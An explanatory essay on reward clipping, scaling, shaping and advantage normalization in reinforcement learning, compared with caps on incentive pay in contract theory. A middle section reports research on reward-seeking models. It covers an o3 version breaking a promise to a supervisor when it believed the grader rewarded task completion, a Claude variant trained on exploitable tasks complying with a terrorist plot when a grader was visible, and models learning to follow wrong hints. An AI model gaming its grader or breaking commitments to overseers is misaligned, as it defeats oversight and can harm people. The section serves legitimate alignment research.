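# Reward clipping, normalization and bounded rewards compared with caps on incentive pay

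## Rewards in training and payments in contracts

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its behavior and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers use it to teach programs to play video games and control robots, and it is now a standard late stage in training large language models. The score for a single step is called the reward. Engineers often adjust the raw score from a game or grader before the training algorithm uses it. They cut off large values, divide by a running measure of spread, or squeeze the score into a fixed range, mainly to keep training stable.

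Employers' caps on commissions and bonuses look similar to limits on rewards in machine training. Economists study these caps in contract theory, which examines how payment terms affect behavior, and they have evidence on how managers and salespeople respond to them. How far this work applies to machine training depends on what rewards and payments have in common.

### A learner with two choices

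In a simple example, a warehouse cart starts at a loading bay and can head for a near shelf or a far one. Reaching the near shelf gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Reaching the far shelf takes two steps, with a reward of 0 on the first and 10 on the second. The cart's policy is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. At the start of training, the policy picks each shelf half the time.

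An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of its rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard formula for the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the near shelf returns 1 and the far shelf returns 0.9 × 10 = 9. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the return. If the policy splits its trips evenly between the two shelves, an accurate critic predicts 5 at the loading bay. The advantage of an action is its expected return minus that prediction, which is +4 for the far shelf and −4 for the near one.

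The policy-gradient update turns advantages into changed behavior. After each sampled action the algorithm finds the direction in which to move the policy's parameters θ so that the action becomes likelier, and it moves them by an amount proportional to the advantage:

θ ← θ + α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size, A is the advantage, and π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. Suppose a single parameter sets the chance of choosing the far shelf through a logistic curve, and α is 0.1. One trip to the far shelf then raises that chance from 50 to 55 percent. A trip to the near shelf has the same effect, because its negative advantage makes the near shelf less likely to be chosen. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the critic's prediction a baseline. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The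 reward enters only as a multiplier on the size and sign of a parameter change.

### PPO, reward models and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far this update moves the policy. The algorithm reuses each batch of experience for several updates, during which the policy can drift far from the one that gathered the data. For each sampled action, PPO computes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one. It then maximizes the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, with ε commonly set to 0.2. Once ρ leaves the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε in the direction the advantage A favors, the sample no longer contributes to the gradient. In PPO code, "clip" usually refers to this limit on policy change rather than a limit on the reward.

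No simple program can compute the reward for a task such as writing a helpful answer, so developers collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a reward model, a network that predicts those judgments as a score. The score is a proxy for quality, and a policy strongly optimized to raise it can learn to produce bad text that scores well. Developers usually guard against this with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities drift from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the penalized reward for PPO as r = r_θ − β·D_KL, where r_θ is the reward model's score, D_KL is the drift and β is the weight of the penalty.

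Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1 while the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answers then get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. As Lambert notes, GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the training loss, so the division by the standard deviation then applies to the rewards but not to the penalty.

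### Pay when the employer cannot see the work

Contract theory starts with a principal, who sets the pay, and an agent, whose actions the principal cannot observe. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) restates the classic model. The agent chooses among actions that differ in cost to the agent, and each action makes some outcomes more likely than others. Because the action is hidden, the contract can tie payments only to outcomes. The principal wants to maximize the expected value of the outcome minus the payment. The agent picks the action with the highest expected payment minus the action's cost.

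In one step of an example from the same paper, a diligent action costs the agent 0.8 and brings a good outcome 90 percent of the time, while an idle action costs nothing and brings it 10 percent of the time. The good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. Without pay, the agent idles and the principal can expect 0.16. A payment b for the good outcome makes diligence worthwhile once 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, which means b must be at least 1. At b = 1, the principal expects 1.4 in value, pays 0.9 on average and keeps 0.5, while the agent gains an average of 0.1 after the cost of the action.

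The agent gets that surplus of 0.1 because of limited liability, the rule that a payment may not fall below a floor, here zero. Without the floor, the principal could pay 0.9 after a good outcome and collect a fine of 0.1 after a bad one. The agent would still have no reason to idle but would have no surplus. Under the participation constraint, the contract must also leave the agent at least as well off as turning it down. If other work would give the agent a surplus of 0.3, neither contract pays enough.

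Real pay plans are often simpler. A piece rate pays a fixed amount w for each of q units, so pay is w × q. With a cap K, pay is the smaller of w × q and K, so it stops rising once output reaches K/w. Employers may apply a cap per item, per period or in total. In the example above, capping the payment at 0.9 would defeat the contract's purpose, because the agent would go back to idling. Contract theory favors caps only under particular conditions.

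### What engineers do to the reward

Clipping, scaling and bounding act before the algorithm computes advantages, and advantage normalization acts after.

| Operation | Formula | What it acts on | Nearest feature of a pay plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward clipping | clip(r, −c, c) = max(−c, min(r, c)) | Each reward, before the rewards add up to a return | A cap and a floor on each item |
| Reward scaling | r / (s + ε), where s is a running standard deviation of returns | Each reward, before the rewards add up to a return | A piece rate that the employer keeps resetting |
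| Bounded score | σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), or another bounded curve | A reward model's score x for a whole response, usually before the KL charge | A bonus that flattens toward a ceiling |
| Advantage normalization | (A − mean) / standard deviation | The advantages in a batch or group | Pay relative to coworkers |

The small ε in the scaling formula only prevents division by zero. The effective reward is the signal that reaches the policy update after all of these steps, and it can differ from the raw reward in which choice it favors as well as in size. With c set to 1, clipping turns the far shelf's 10 into a 1, which discounting shrinks to 0.9, and the near shelf becomes the better choice. The sigmoid σ turns a score of 1 into 0.73 and a score of 10 into 0.99995, so a further ten points would add almost nothing.

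### Where the comparison with pay holds, and where it fails

Reward functions and pay contracts are similar in form. Each maps something measurable to a number, and behavior responds to differences in that number. A commission that stops rising above a quota gives a salesperson no reason to sell beyond it, and a reward clipped at 1 gives the learner no signal that 10 was better than 1. In both cases, the designer also works with a stand-in for what they care about. A developer can read every word that a language model writes, so the action is not hidden in the economist's sense, but the developer often cannot observe whether a long answer is right or how the network arrived at it.

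The rest of the contract model applies poorly to training. A model in training cannot refuse the terms, so nothing corresponds to the participation constraint. An employee would resign if pay fell by 100 under every outcome, but subtracting 100 from the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the advantages that GRPO computes unchanged.

Reward also costs the designer nothing, whether it is 1 or 10. In the contract model, by contrast, the principal pays for every reward, and much of the theory is about getting effort for less money. Ivanov and colleagues object to reward shaping, the practice of adjusting rewards to steer learners, partly because it ignores the cost of intervening. That objection has force when separate companies own the AI systems and one must pay another, but little when a laboratory trains its own model. An employer's wish to save on wages is therefore no argument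 for clipping rewards.

A learner also has no utility of wealth. People usually value an extra dollar less as they grow richer, and many prefer a certain $10 to an even chance of $20 or nothing. The policy gradient follows the expected return, which is the same for a certain reward of 10 and an even chance of 20, although the gamble makes the updates noisier. The learner carries no savings from one episode to the next and has no built-in preference for leisure. Its default behavior is whatever earlier training made likely. In language-model training, the closest equivalent to a worker's dislike of effort is the KL penalty, and the designer sets its size.

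Contracts and training rewards also differ in when they can affect behavior. A salesperson can read a contract and work toward a bonus that nobody has yet earned. A policy-gradient learner has to sample a reward before that reward can change its behavior, so even a large reward has no effect if the learner never tries the behavior that earns it.

### Incentive or selection

Pay motivates workers because they want money, but researchers dispute whether a trained model comes to want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in general it does not, and that reward is better understood as strengthening the computations behind rewarded actions. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can, which strengthens the robot's routines for spotting trash and picking it up. By the time the robot can understand what the button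 does, its decisions are already about trash, and pressing the button itself would not help it pick up any.

Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing reward-maximizers, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the training environment, training selects equally for reaching red objects.

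*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives an exact formula for how a training update changes the average level of any trait that can be read off the text. Each pair of prompt and response has a score s for the trait, and ω is the ratio of the pair's probability after the update to its probability before. The change in the trait's average level is the covariance of ω and s, which is a special case of the Price equation from biology. The researchers tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt, rewarding only correct answers. Where the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The reward formula did not include hints, but the models learned to follow them because doing so went along with being right in training.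 Clipping or rescaling a reward changes ω, so it can change which of these unrewarded traits spread.

According to a 2023 note, Turner's essay applies only to policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, according to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*. The disagreement is partly about which algorithm is meant. The early deep-learning Atari programs, for example, predicted the return of each action and took the action with the highest prediction, so they compared estimated rewards whenever they acted. The essay also left open what happens when training begins from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards, so further training can strengthen its reasoning about them from the first update.

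In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. They accept that a model can earn high reward without any concept of reward, so good scores alone cannot show that it is reward-seeking. To change what the model believes, they train one copy on invented documents in which the grader favors one behavior and the developer's leadership favors the opposite. They then train a second copy on documents that reverse these preferences, and compare how the two copies behave.

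The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports tests on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needs that tool to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. The increase in this gap was weaker or uncertain on some of the coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reported that the effect did not replicate on the open model Olmo 3. The trend in o3 therefore looks solid for that run, but it is too early to treat it as a general result of reinforcement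 learning.

Where the tendency appears, it may depend on context. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks with exploitable flaws. The model still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but it could be made to comply when the prompt said it was being graded and a grader was plainly visible.

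These findings are more compatible than the slogans make them sound. Training changes a model by selection, and attention to the grader is one of the traits that selection can spread. *Physics of RL*, a post based on a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes this trait more likely to spread. That seems plausible, since pleasing the grader earns reward on more tasks than a habit that helps on only one.

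The researchers in the o3 experiment changed the model's beliefs and left its past rewards alone. This is relevant to capped pay because employees also respond to announced terms, before their pay changes. A cap on reward can shape an ordinary learner only through the rewards it receives in training, whereas a reward-seeking model might also respond to a cap it only believes exists.

Developers could use reward as a wage for a model that wants only a limited amount of it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the safety organization Redwood Research, proposes giving a model the scores it wants for as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers, with a small bonus for good work. Its example is a model that would not trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything carrying more than a 1 percent chance of 0. This model is easy to satisfy because it wants no reward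 above 1, whereas a model that always wanted a higher score could still gain by cheating.

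## How to tell whether a change to the reward changes the best behavior

Clipping every reward at 1 made the near shelf the better choice for the warehouse cart. Dividing every reward by 10 keeps the far shelf the better choice, because it reduces the far shelf's reward from 10 to 1 and the near shelf's from 1 to 0.1. After discounting, the far shelf is worth 0.9 and the near shelf 0.1.

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The test of a change to the reward is whether the same policies are optimal before and after it. Four questions, taken in order, settle most cases:

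1. Is the change a positive rescaling, a constant shift, potential-based shaping (a bonus for progress with a matching charge for going back) or a nonlinear function such as a clip?
2. Does it act on each reward, on the whole return or on the advantage?
3. Are the outcomes of actions random?
4. Can the policy's choices make the episode end earlier or later?

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the best behavior. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided it treats the end of the episode correctly. Adding a constant to each reward is sure to preserve the best behavior only if the policy cannot affect how long the episode lasts. A nonlinear function that keeps larger values larger is guaranteed to preserve it only if the function is applied to the whole return and nothing is random. In other cases the function may still leave the best behavior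 unchanged, but the designer has to work out the new optimum to know.

### Rescaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by a positive number k multiplies each policy's expected return by k. A policy that was ahead by 8 is then ahead by 8k, so the order of the policies cannot change. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this is true however the environment responds to actions. Every term must be multiplied by the same k, including penalties. According to *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), rescaling the reward when there is a KL penalty preserves the optimum only if the penalty's weight changes by the same factor.

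Adding a constant b to each reward adds b × T to the return of an episode that lasts T steps, or b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) with a discount factor γ. If every episode has the same length, every return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if discounted rewards continue forever, because every return then shifts by b/(1 − γ). But if the policy can influence T, a positive b favors longer episodes and a negative b favors shorter ones, which can change which policy is best.

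Suppose finishing a task takes ten steps and earns a reward of 1, while quitting takes one step and earns 0, with no discounting. An engineer who wants the learner to hurry might subtract 0.2 per step. Finishing is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 and quitting −0.2, so the best policy is to quit at once. Quitting becomes better than finishing when the penalty per step exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11. A smaller penalty encourages speed without making quitting worthwhile.

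A shift in the other direction can make a learner avoid its goal. If a robot loses 1 per step until it arrives, the best policy takes the shortest route. If 2 is added to each reward, the robot gains 1 per step, so the best policy never arrives. Subtracting the average reward from each reward is also a shift, and it can cause either problem.

This problem also arises in reward models trained on human comparisons, where it is harder to notice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers people comparing two equally long clips of behavior, under the usual assumption that they favor the clip with more total reward. Adding a constant to every step changes both totals equally, so no amount of this data can determine the constant. But when episodes vary in length, the constant can decide which policy is best. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking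 it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating every finished episode as if it continued forever in a state where the reward is 0, which gives the learned rewards a fixed zero point.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add a bonus for progress when the real reward comes late. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a few states. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and moves toward the goal earn a bonus of 3. A move toward the goal therefore gives 2 in total and a move away gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal.

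Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving up in potential pays and moving down costs. Over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extras are

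[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel the same way, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, every return from a given starting state falls by the same Φ(s₀), whichever route the learner takes. In a task that never ends, the γᵀ term goes to 0 as long as the potential is bounded.

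Suppose the cart's loading bay has a potential of 2, the halfway point to the far shelf has 5, and both shelves have 0. The reward for going to the near shelf is now 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. On the way to the far shelf, the reward is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 for the first step and 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 for the second, for a return of 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7. The original returns were 1 and 9, so both have dropped by 2. The cart also now gets a positive reward for the first step toward the far shelf, instead of 0.

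The guarantee that the best behavior stays the same requires the potential to be 0 when an episode ends. If the near shelf had a potential of 10, going there would return 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 8 and beat the far shelf's 7. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately breaks this rule, giving up the guarantee to keep encouraging exploration. Time limits cause a smaller error, because an episode that runs out of time usually stops in a state whose potential is not 0. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is about 4 percent of that potential.

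Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026) cautions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this does not rule out other bonuses. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that from facts about the task.

Removing the penalty for moving away from the goal can still ruin training with modern methods. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) used PPO to train agents to cross a small grid through a gap in a wall or a strip of lava. In 20 runs, they rewarded the agent for moving closer to the goal and did not penalize it for moving away, which amounts to a floor of zero on the shaping reward. None of the 20 agents learned the task. The researchers calculated that stepping back and forth between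 two neighboring squares forever would earn about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, roughly what reaching the goal is worth.

### Nonlinear functions

Applying a strictly increasing function to every reward keeps the rewards in the same order. If an episode has one step and the outcome of each action is certain, the best action therefore remains best. Clipping can make different rewards equal because it sets every reward beyond a limit to that limit. In the same one-step case, the original best action still has the highest reward after clipping, but other actions may tie with it.

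This rule can fail when rewards depend on chance. For example, an agent might have to choose between a sure reward of 2 and a 30 percent chance of 10, with nothing otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 3, so the best policy is to take it. Clipping at 1 turns both 2 and 10 into 1, so the sure reward is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.3, and the best policy is to choose the sure reward. Taking the square root also reverses the choice, even though it keeps different rewards different, because the sure reward is then worth 1.41 and the gamble 0.95.

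An expected value depends on how far apart the outcomes are as well as on their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* has an example in which a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action has an expected value of 0.5 if the win is 11, which makes it the better choice, but −0.5 if the win is 9, which makes it the worse one. In both cases a win is better than safety and safety is better than a loss, so the ranking of outcomes alone cannot determine which action is best.

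Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed which reward changes preserve every choice between gambles over whole episodes. Apart from changes to rewards the learner can never reach, the only ones are positive rescaling and potential-based shaping that gives all starting states the same potential. This parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's result in utility theory that choices between gambles fix a person's utilities up to a positive multiple and a constant. Clipping is therefore not generally guaranteed to preserve the best behavior when outcomes are random.

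When rewards are added up, clipping each one can change which behavior is best, even if every outcome is certain. Suppose one route gives a reward of 10 once, and another gives 2 on each of two steps. Without discounting, the totals are 10 and 4. Clipping each reward at 1 changes them to 1 and 2, so the worse route now has the higher total. Similarly, clipping in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man makes a ghost count no more than a pellet. Clipping the total at 1 instead would make the two routes tie. An increasing function of the whole return can never reverse the order of two certain episodes, because it is applied after the rewards are added. It can still reverse a choice between gambles, as the one-step example shows.

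A nonlinear change may leave the optimum alone in a particular task, and the way to find out is to solve the task again. With a ceiling of c on each reward, where c is between 1 and 10, the cart's near shelf returns 1 and its far shelf 0.9c. The far shelf is better as long as c is above 1.11. A ceiling of 5 therefore cuts the largest reward in half without changing the best policy. Skalse and colleagues give the general version of this check. A new reward R′ keeps the same optimal actions if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

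E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the originally optimal actions and no others. Here Ψ(s) is the best expected return from s under the new reward. For a language model nobody can compute Ψ, so engineers have to rely on the general rules or on experiments.

### How ceilings and floors change the value of risk

A reward with a ceiling rises one for one up to the ceiling and then stops. Its graph is concave, meaning that its slope never increases, and a concave schedule makes gambles less attractive. The cost of a ceiling c is the expected amount by which the reward R would have exceeded it:

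E[min(R, c)] = E[R] − E[max(R − c, 0)]

In the example above, a ceiling of 1 lowers the sure reward of 2 by 1. It lowers the gamble's prize by 9, and because the prize is won 30 percent of the time, the gamble's average reward falls by 2.7. The ceiling doesn't affect a gamble whose outcomes are all below it.

A floor f has the opposite effect. The schedule is flat at first and then rises, which makes it convex, and the floor adds the expected amount by which the reward would have fallen below it:

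E[max(R, f)] = E[R] + E[max(f − R, 0)]

In the reverse example, one action loses 2 for certain and the other has a 30 percent chance of losing 10. Their expected values are −2 and −3, so the best policy chooses the certain loss. A reward floor of −1 changes the expected values to −1 and −0.3, so the best policy now chooses the 30 percent chance of losing 10.

Clipping at both ends therefore discourages gambles that could bring large gains and encourages gambles that risk large losses. A sigmoid does the same more gradually, since it is convex below 0 and concave above. When a gamble could bring either a large gain or a large loss, clipping can give a good bet and a bad one the same value. In the example with an even chance of a win or a loss, where the loss is 10, the risky action is better than the safe one if the win is 11 and worse if it is 9. Clipping to between −1 and 1 makes the risky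 action worth exactly 0, the same as the safe one, in both cases.

Limits on each reward also affect how rewards are spread over time. The ceiling favored two rewards of 2 over one of 10. A floor of −1 likewise favors one loss of 10 over two losses of 2, because each of these losses becomes −1. For a robot, that could make one serious crash preferable to two scrapes.

Pay schedules can have the same curves. A salesperson near a commission cap has less to gain from a risky large account, and an employee protected by limited liability shares in a gamble's gains but not its losses. A learner has no risk preference of its own, so any caution or recklessness about the raw reward in the optimal policy comes from the shape of the schedule.

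### Changes to the advantage

A constant added to the advantage behaves differently from a constant added to each reward. The update multiplies the advantage by ∇ log π(a | s). Averaged over the actions that the policy might take, that gradient is zero:

Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The last steps hold because the probabilities always sum to 1. Adding a constant to every advantage in a given situation therefore doesn't change the average update, even in a task where adding the same constant to each reward would make quitting the best policy.

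Normalizing also cancels earlier scaling and shifting of the rewards. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) considers episodes of equal length in which every reward r becomes kr + b, with k positive. Each return G then becomes kG + B for some constant B. The mean changes the same way and the standard deviation is multiplied by k, so (G − mean)/standard deviation stays the same. In the earlier GRPO example, scoring right and wrong answers 10 and −5 instead of 1 and 0 would leave every advantage unchanged.

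Clipping the advantage has a different effect, because the advantage depends on what the policy currently does. In the earlier choice between a sure 2 and a 30 percent chance of 10, an accurate critic predicts an average reward of 2 + p for a policy that gambles with probability p. The sure reward then has an advantage of −p, and the gamble's is 8 − p after a win and −2 − p after a loss. Without clipping, the gamble's average advantage is 1 − p, which is always higher than −p, so training steadily raises p. With advantages clipped to between −1 and 1, the gamble's average becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is higher than −p only when p is above 0.4. A policy that starts out gambling half the time learns to gamble, while one that starts at 30 percent learns to take the sure reward. The raw reward still has one best policy, but the result of training now depends on the starting point.

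### Why an optimal policy may still be hard to learn

A change can pass every test so far and still stop the learner from finding the best policy. The clearest case is a flat stretch in the reward. If every action the policy samples earns the same amount, the reward only multiplies the gradient by a constant, and the average update is zero. With an accurate critic, every advantage is also zero.

Suppose a controller chooses a number x and the reward is 10 − |x − 20|, so the best choice is 20. Setting all negative rewards to 0 doesn't change the best choice. But a policy that has so far sampled only numbers between −5 and 5 would get 0 every time, so it would have nothing to learn from. Without the floor, it would get −10 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 1, so training would push it toward higher numbers.

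Rescaling rewards changes the size of each update. One trip to the far shelf raised the chance of choosing it from 50 to 55 percent. With the same step size, rewards ten times larger would raise the chance to 88 percent, so one lucky reward could largely determine the policy. Rewards a hundred times smaller would raise it by only 0.05 percentage points. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) treats reward scale as another way of setting the learning rate.

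That paper is mainly about constant shifts, which can affect exploration even where they leave the optimum unchanged. The learners it studies estimate the value of each action, typically starting near zero. If a shift makes all rewards positive, tried actions look better than untried ones, so the learner tends to repeat them. If a shift makes all rewards negative, untried actions look better and the learner explores more. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the value estimates at Φ. Bahrpeyma notes that this exact equivalence applies to learners that store their estimates in a table, and may not extend to neural networks.

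Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments show how much the choice of potential matters. Their agents saw only the squares around them, and the task itself rewarded only reaching the goal. On the lava task, with a seven-by-seven view, agents without shaping succeeded 76 percent of the time at the end of training. A potential based on the shortest open path raised that to 93 percent. With a potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, agents succeeded 61 percent of the time, but the runs varied too much to establish that this was worse than no shaping.

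The straight-line potential also more than doubled early deaths in the lava, from 23 to 53 percent of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps. This is partly because the rule that protects the optimum requires the potential to be 0 when an episode ends, including when the agent falls into lava. The potential was negative everywhere else, so halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards come to the same total either way, so dying is never optimal. But PPO learns from individual steps and short stretches of an episode, and an untrained critic cannot yet correct for the larger immediate reward from stepping into lava.

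With the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs got stuck in loops and never learned the easier task, which had a wall instead of lava, when the agent had a five-by-five view. All ten runs without shaping succeeded. The researchers suspected that the loops came from discounting, which gave the agent a tiny bonus even for standing still. Raising the potential by a constant turned that bonus into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause of the loops is still unknown. The experiments used small grids and a single PPO configuration, so the failure rates may not carry over to other tasks.

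## When contract theory recommends a cap on pay

Contract theory recommends a cap on pay mainly when effort prevents bad results but does little to produce exceptional ones. In most other cases, a cap raises what the employer must pay for effort, and if the cap is low enough, no contract can induce effort. The added expense does not matter when training a model, because reward costs the trainer nothing, but a low enough cap on reward can still make it impossible to induce the desired behavior.

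### Paying for the outcome most indicative of effort

Suppose a worker can either work, at a personal cost of 1, or shirk at no cost. The employer sees only whether the result is low, middle or high, and cannot pay less than zero. The worker is risk-neutral, so only average pay and the cost of effort matter to them.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the worker shirks | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
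| Probability if the worker works | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Call the three payments l, m and h. Working is worthwhile if it raises average pay by at least 1:

0.1m + 0.2h − 0.3l ≥ 1

Paying for a low result only makes shirking more attractive. Each dollar promised for a high result adds $0.20 to the incentive to work and costs the employer $0.30 on average, or $1.50 per dollar of incentive. Each dollar promised for a middle result adds $0.10 and costs $0.40, or $4 per dollar of incentive. The cheapest contract therefore pays $5 for a high result and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of $1.50.

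Economists rank outcomes by their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under work divided by its probability under shirking. Here the ratios are 0.5, 1.33 and 3. Paying for an outcome with a ratio R above 1 costs the employer R/(R − 1) in average pay per unit of incentive, so the outcome with the highest ratio is the cheapest to use. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, note that with two actions the best contract always pays only for this outcome. With more actions, the employer solves a linear program for each action to find the lowest average pay at which the agent prefers it to every other. The employer then picks the most profitable action. Dütting et al. also warn that the resulting contracts can be hard to interpret and sensitive to small errors in the probabilities.

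### Adding a cap

With a cap of 4, a high result can supply only 0.8 of the required incentive. The remaining 0.2 has to come from the middle result, which takes a payment of 2. The average cost rises to 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.0. A lower cap pushes more of the pay onto the middle result:

| Cap | Pay for middle | Pay for high | Average pay | Worker's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
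| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Below 3.33 | No contract induces work | | | |

The employer has to redesign the contract to get these results. Cutting the payment of 5 to 4 without changing the other payments would leave an incentive of 0.8, and the worker would shirk. Reward clipping is like this cut, since it lowers the large rewards without raising any others.

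Lowering the cap may also make effort unprofitable for the employer before it makes effort impossible to induce. Suppose the results are worth 0, 4 and 8 to the employer, and work raises their average value from 2 to 4. At a cap of 4, the employer pays 2.0 on average to gain 2, so inducing work brings no profit. At a cap between 3.33 and 4, the employer could still get the worker to work but would do better to pay nothing.

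The limit of 3.33 comes from how much the two rows of probabilities differ. If payments must lie between a floor f and a cap K, the employer creates the strongest incentive by paying K for every outcome that work makes more likely and f for the rest. Work raises the total probability of a middle or high result by 0.3, so the incentive is at most 0.3 × (K − f). The incentive must be at least 1, so K − f must be at least 3.33. Without a cap, any difference between the rows would be enough, because the employer could always promise a larger payment.

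The extra expense comes from the floor and the cap together. Suppose the employer could fine the worker 0.67 for a low result. Paying 4 for a high result and nothing for a middle one would then give an incentive of 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Average pay would be 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, which exactly covers the cost of working, so the cap of 4 would add nothing to the employer's expense.

A cap does the most damage when the best evidence of effort is rare. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, worked through here with particular numbers. A careful job costs the agent 0.25 and always succeeds, while a quick job costs 0.01 and succeeds half the time. Any success is worth 1 to the employer. A rare mark of quality appears on 1 percent of careful jobs and 0.04 percent of quick ones. If the employer pays 25 for the mark and nothing otherwise,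 it gets careful work for 0.25 on average and keeps 0.75. With a cap of 1, it has to pay mostly for ordinary success and keeps about 0.52.

Chen and colleagues prove that a cap can reduce the employer's profit to an arbitrarily small fraction of the uncapped profit. This can happen only if the uncapped profit is tiny compared with the value of the best outcome, because otherwise the employer could pay a simple share of the value, which never exceeds that value, and still earn a reasonable fraction of the uncapped profit.

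### What carries over to a trained model

A developer doesn't mind whether the average reward is 1.5 or 2.0, but the lower limit on the cap still applies if the reward has to outweigh a fixed penalty. Suppose a careful answer is longer than a careless one, so a length penalty lowers its reward by an extra 1, and a grader scores the two kinds of answer as low, middle or high with the probabilities in the example. Rewards between 0 and 3 can favor the careful answer by at most 0.9, so the careless answer remains best however the developer assigns them. To change this, the developer can widen the range or reduce the penalty. Rewards can be negative, so clipping them to between −c and c gives a range of 2c, and c has to be at least 1.67. If there is no fixed penalty, any range above zero is wide enough.

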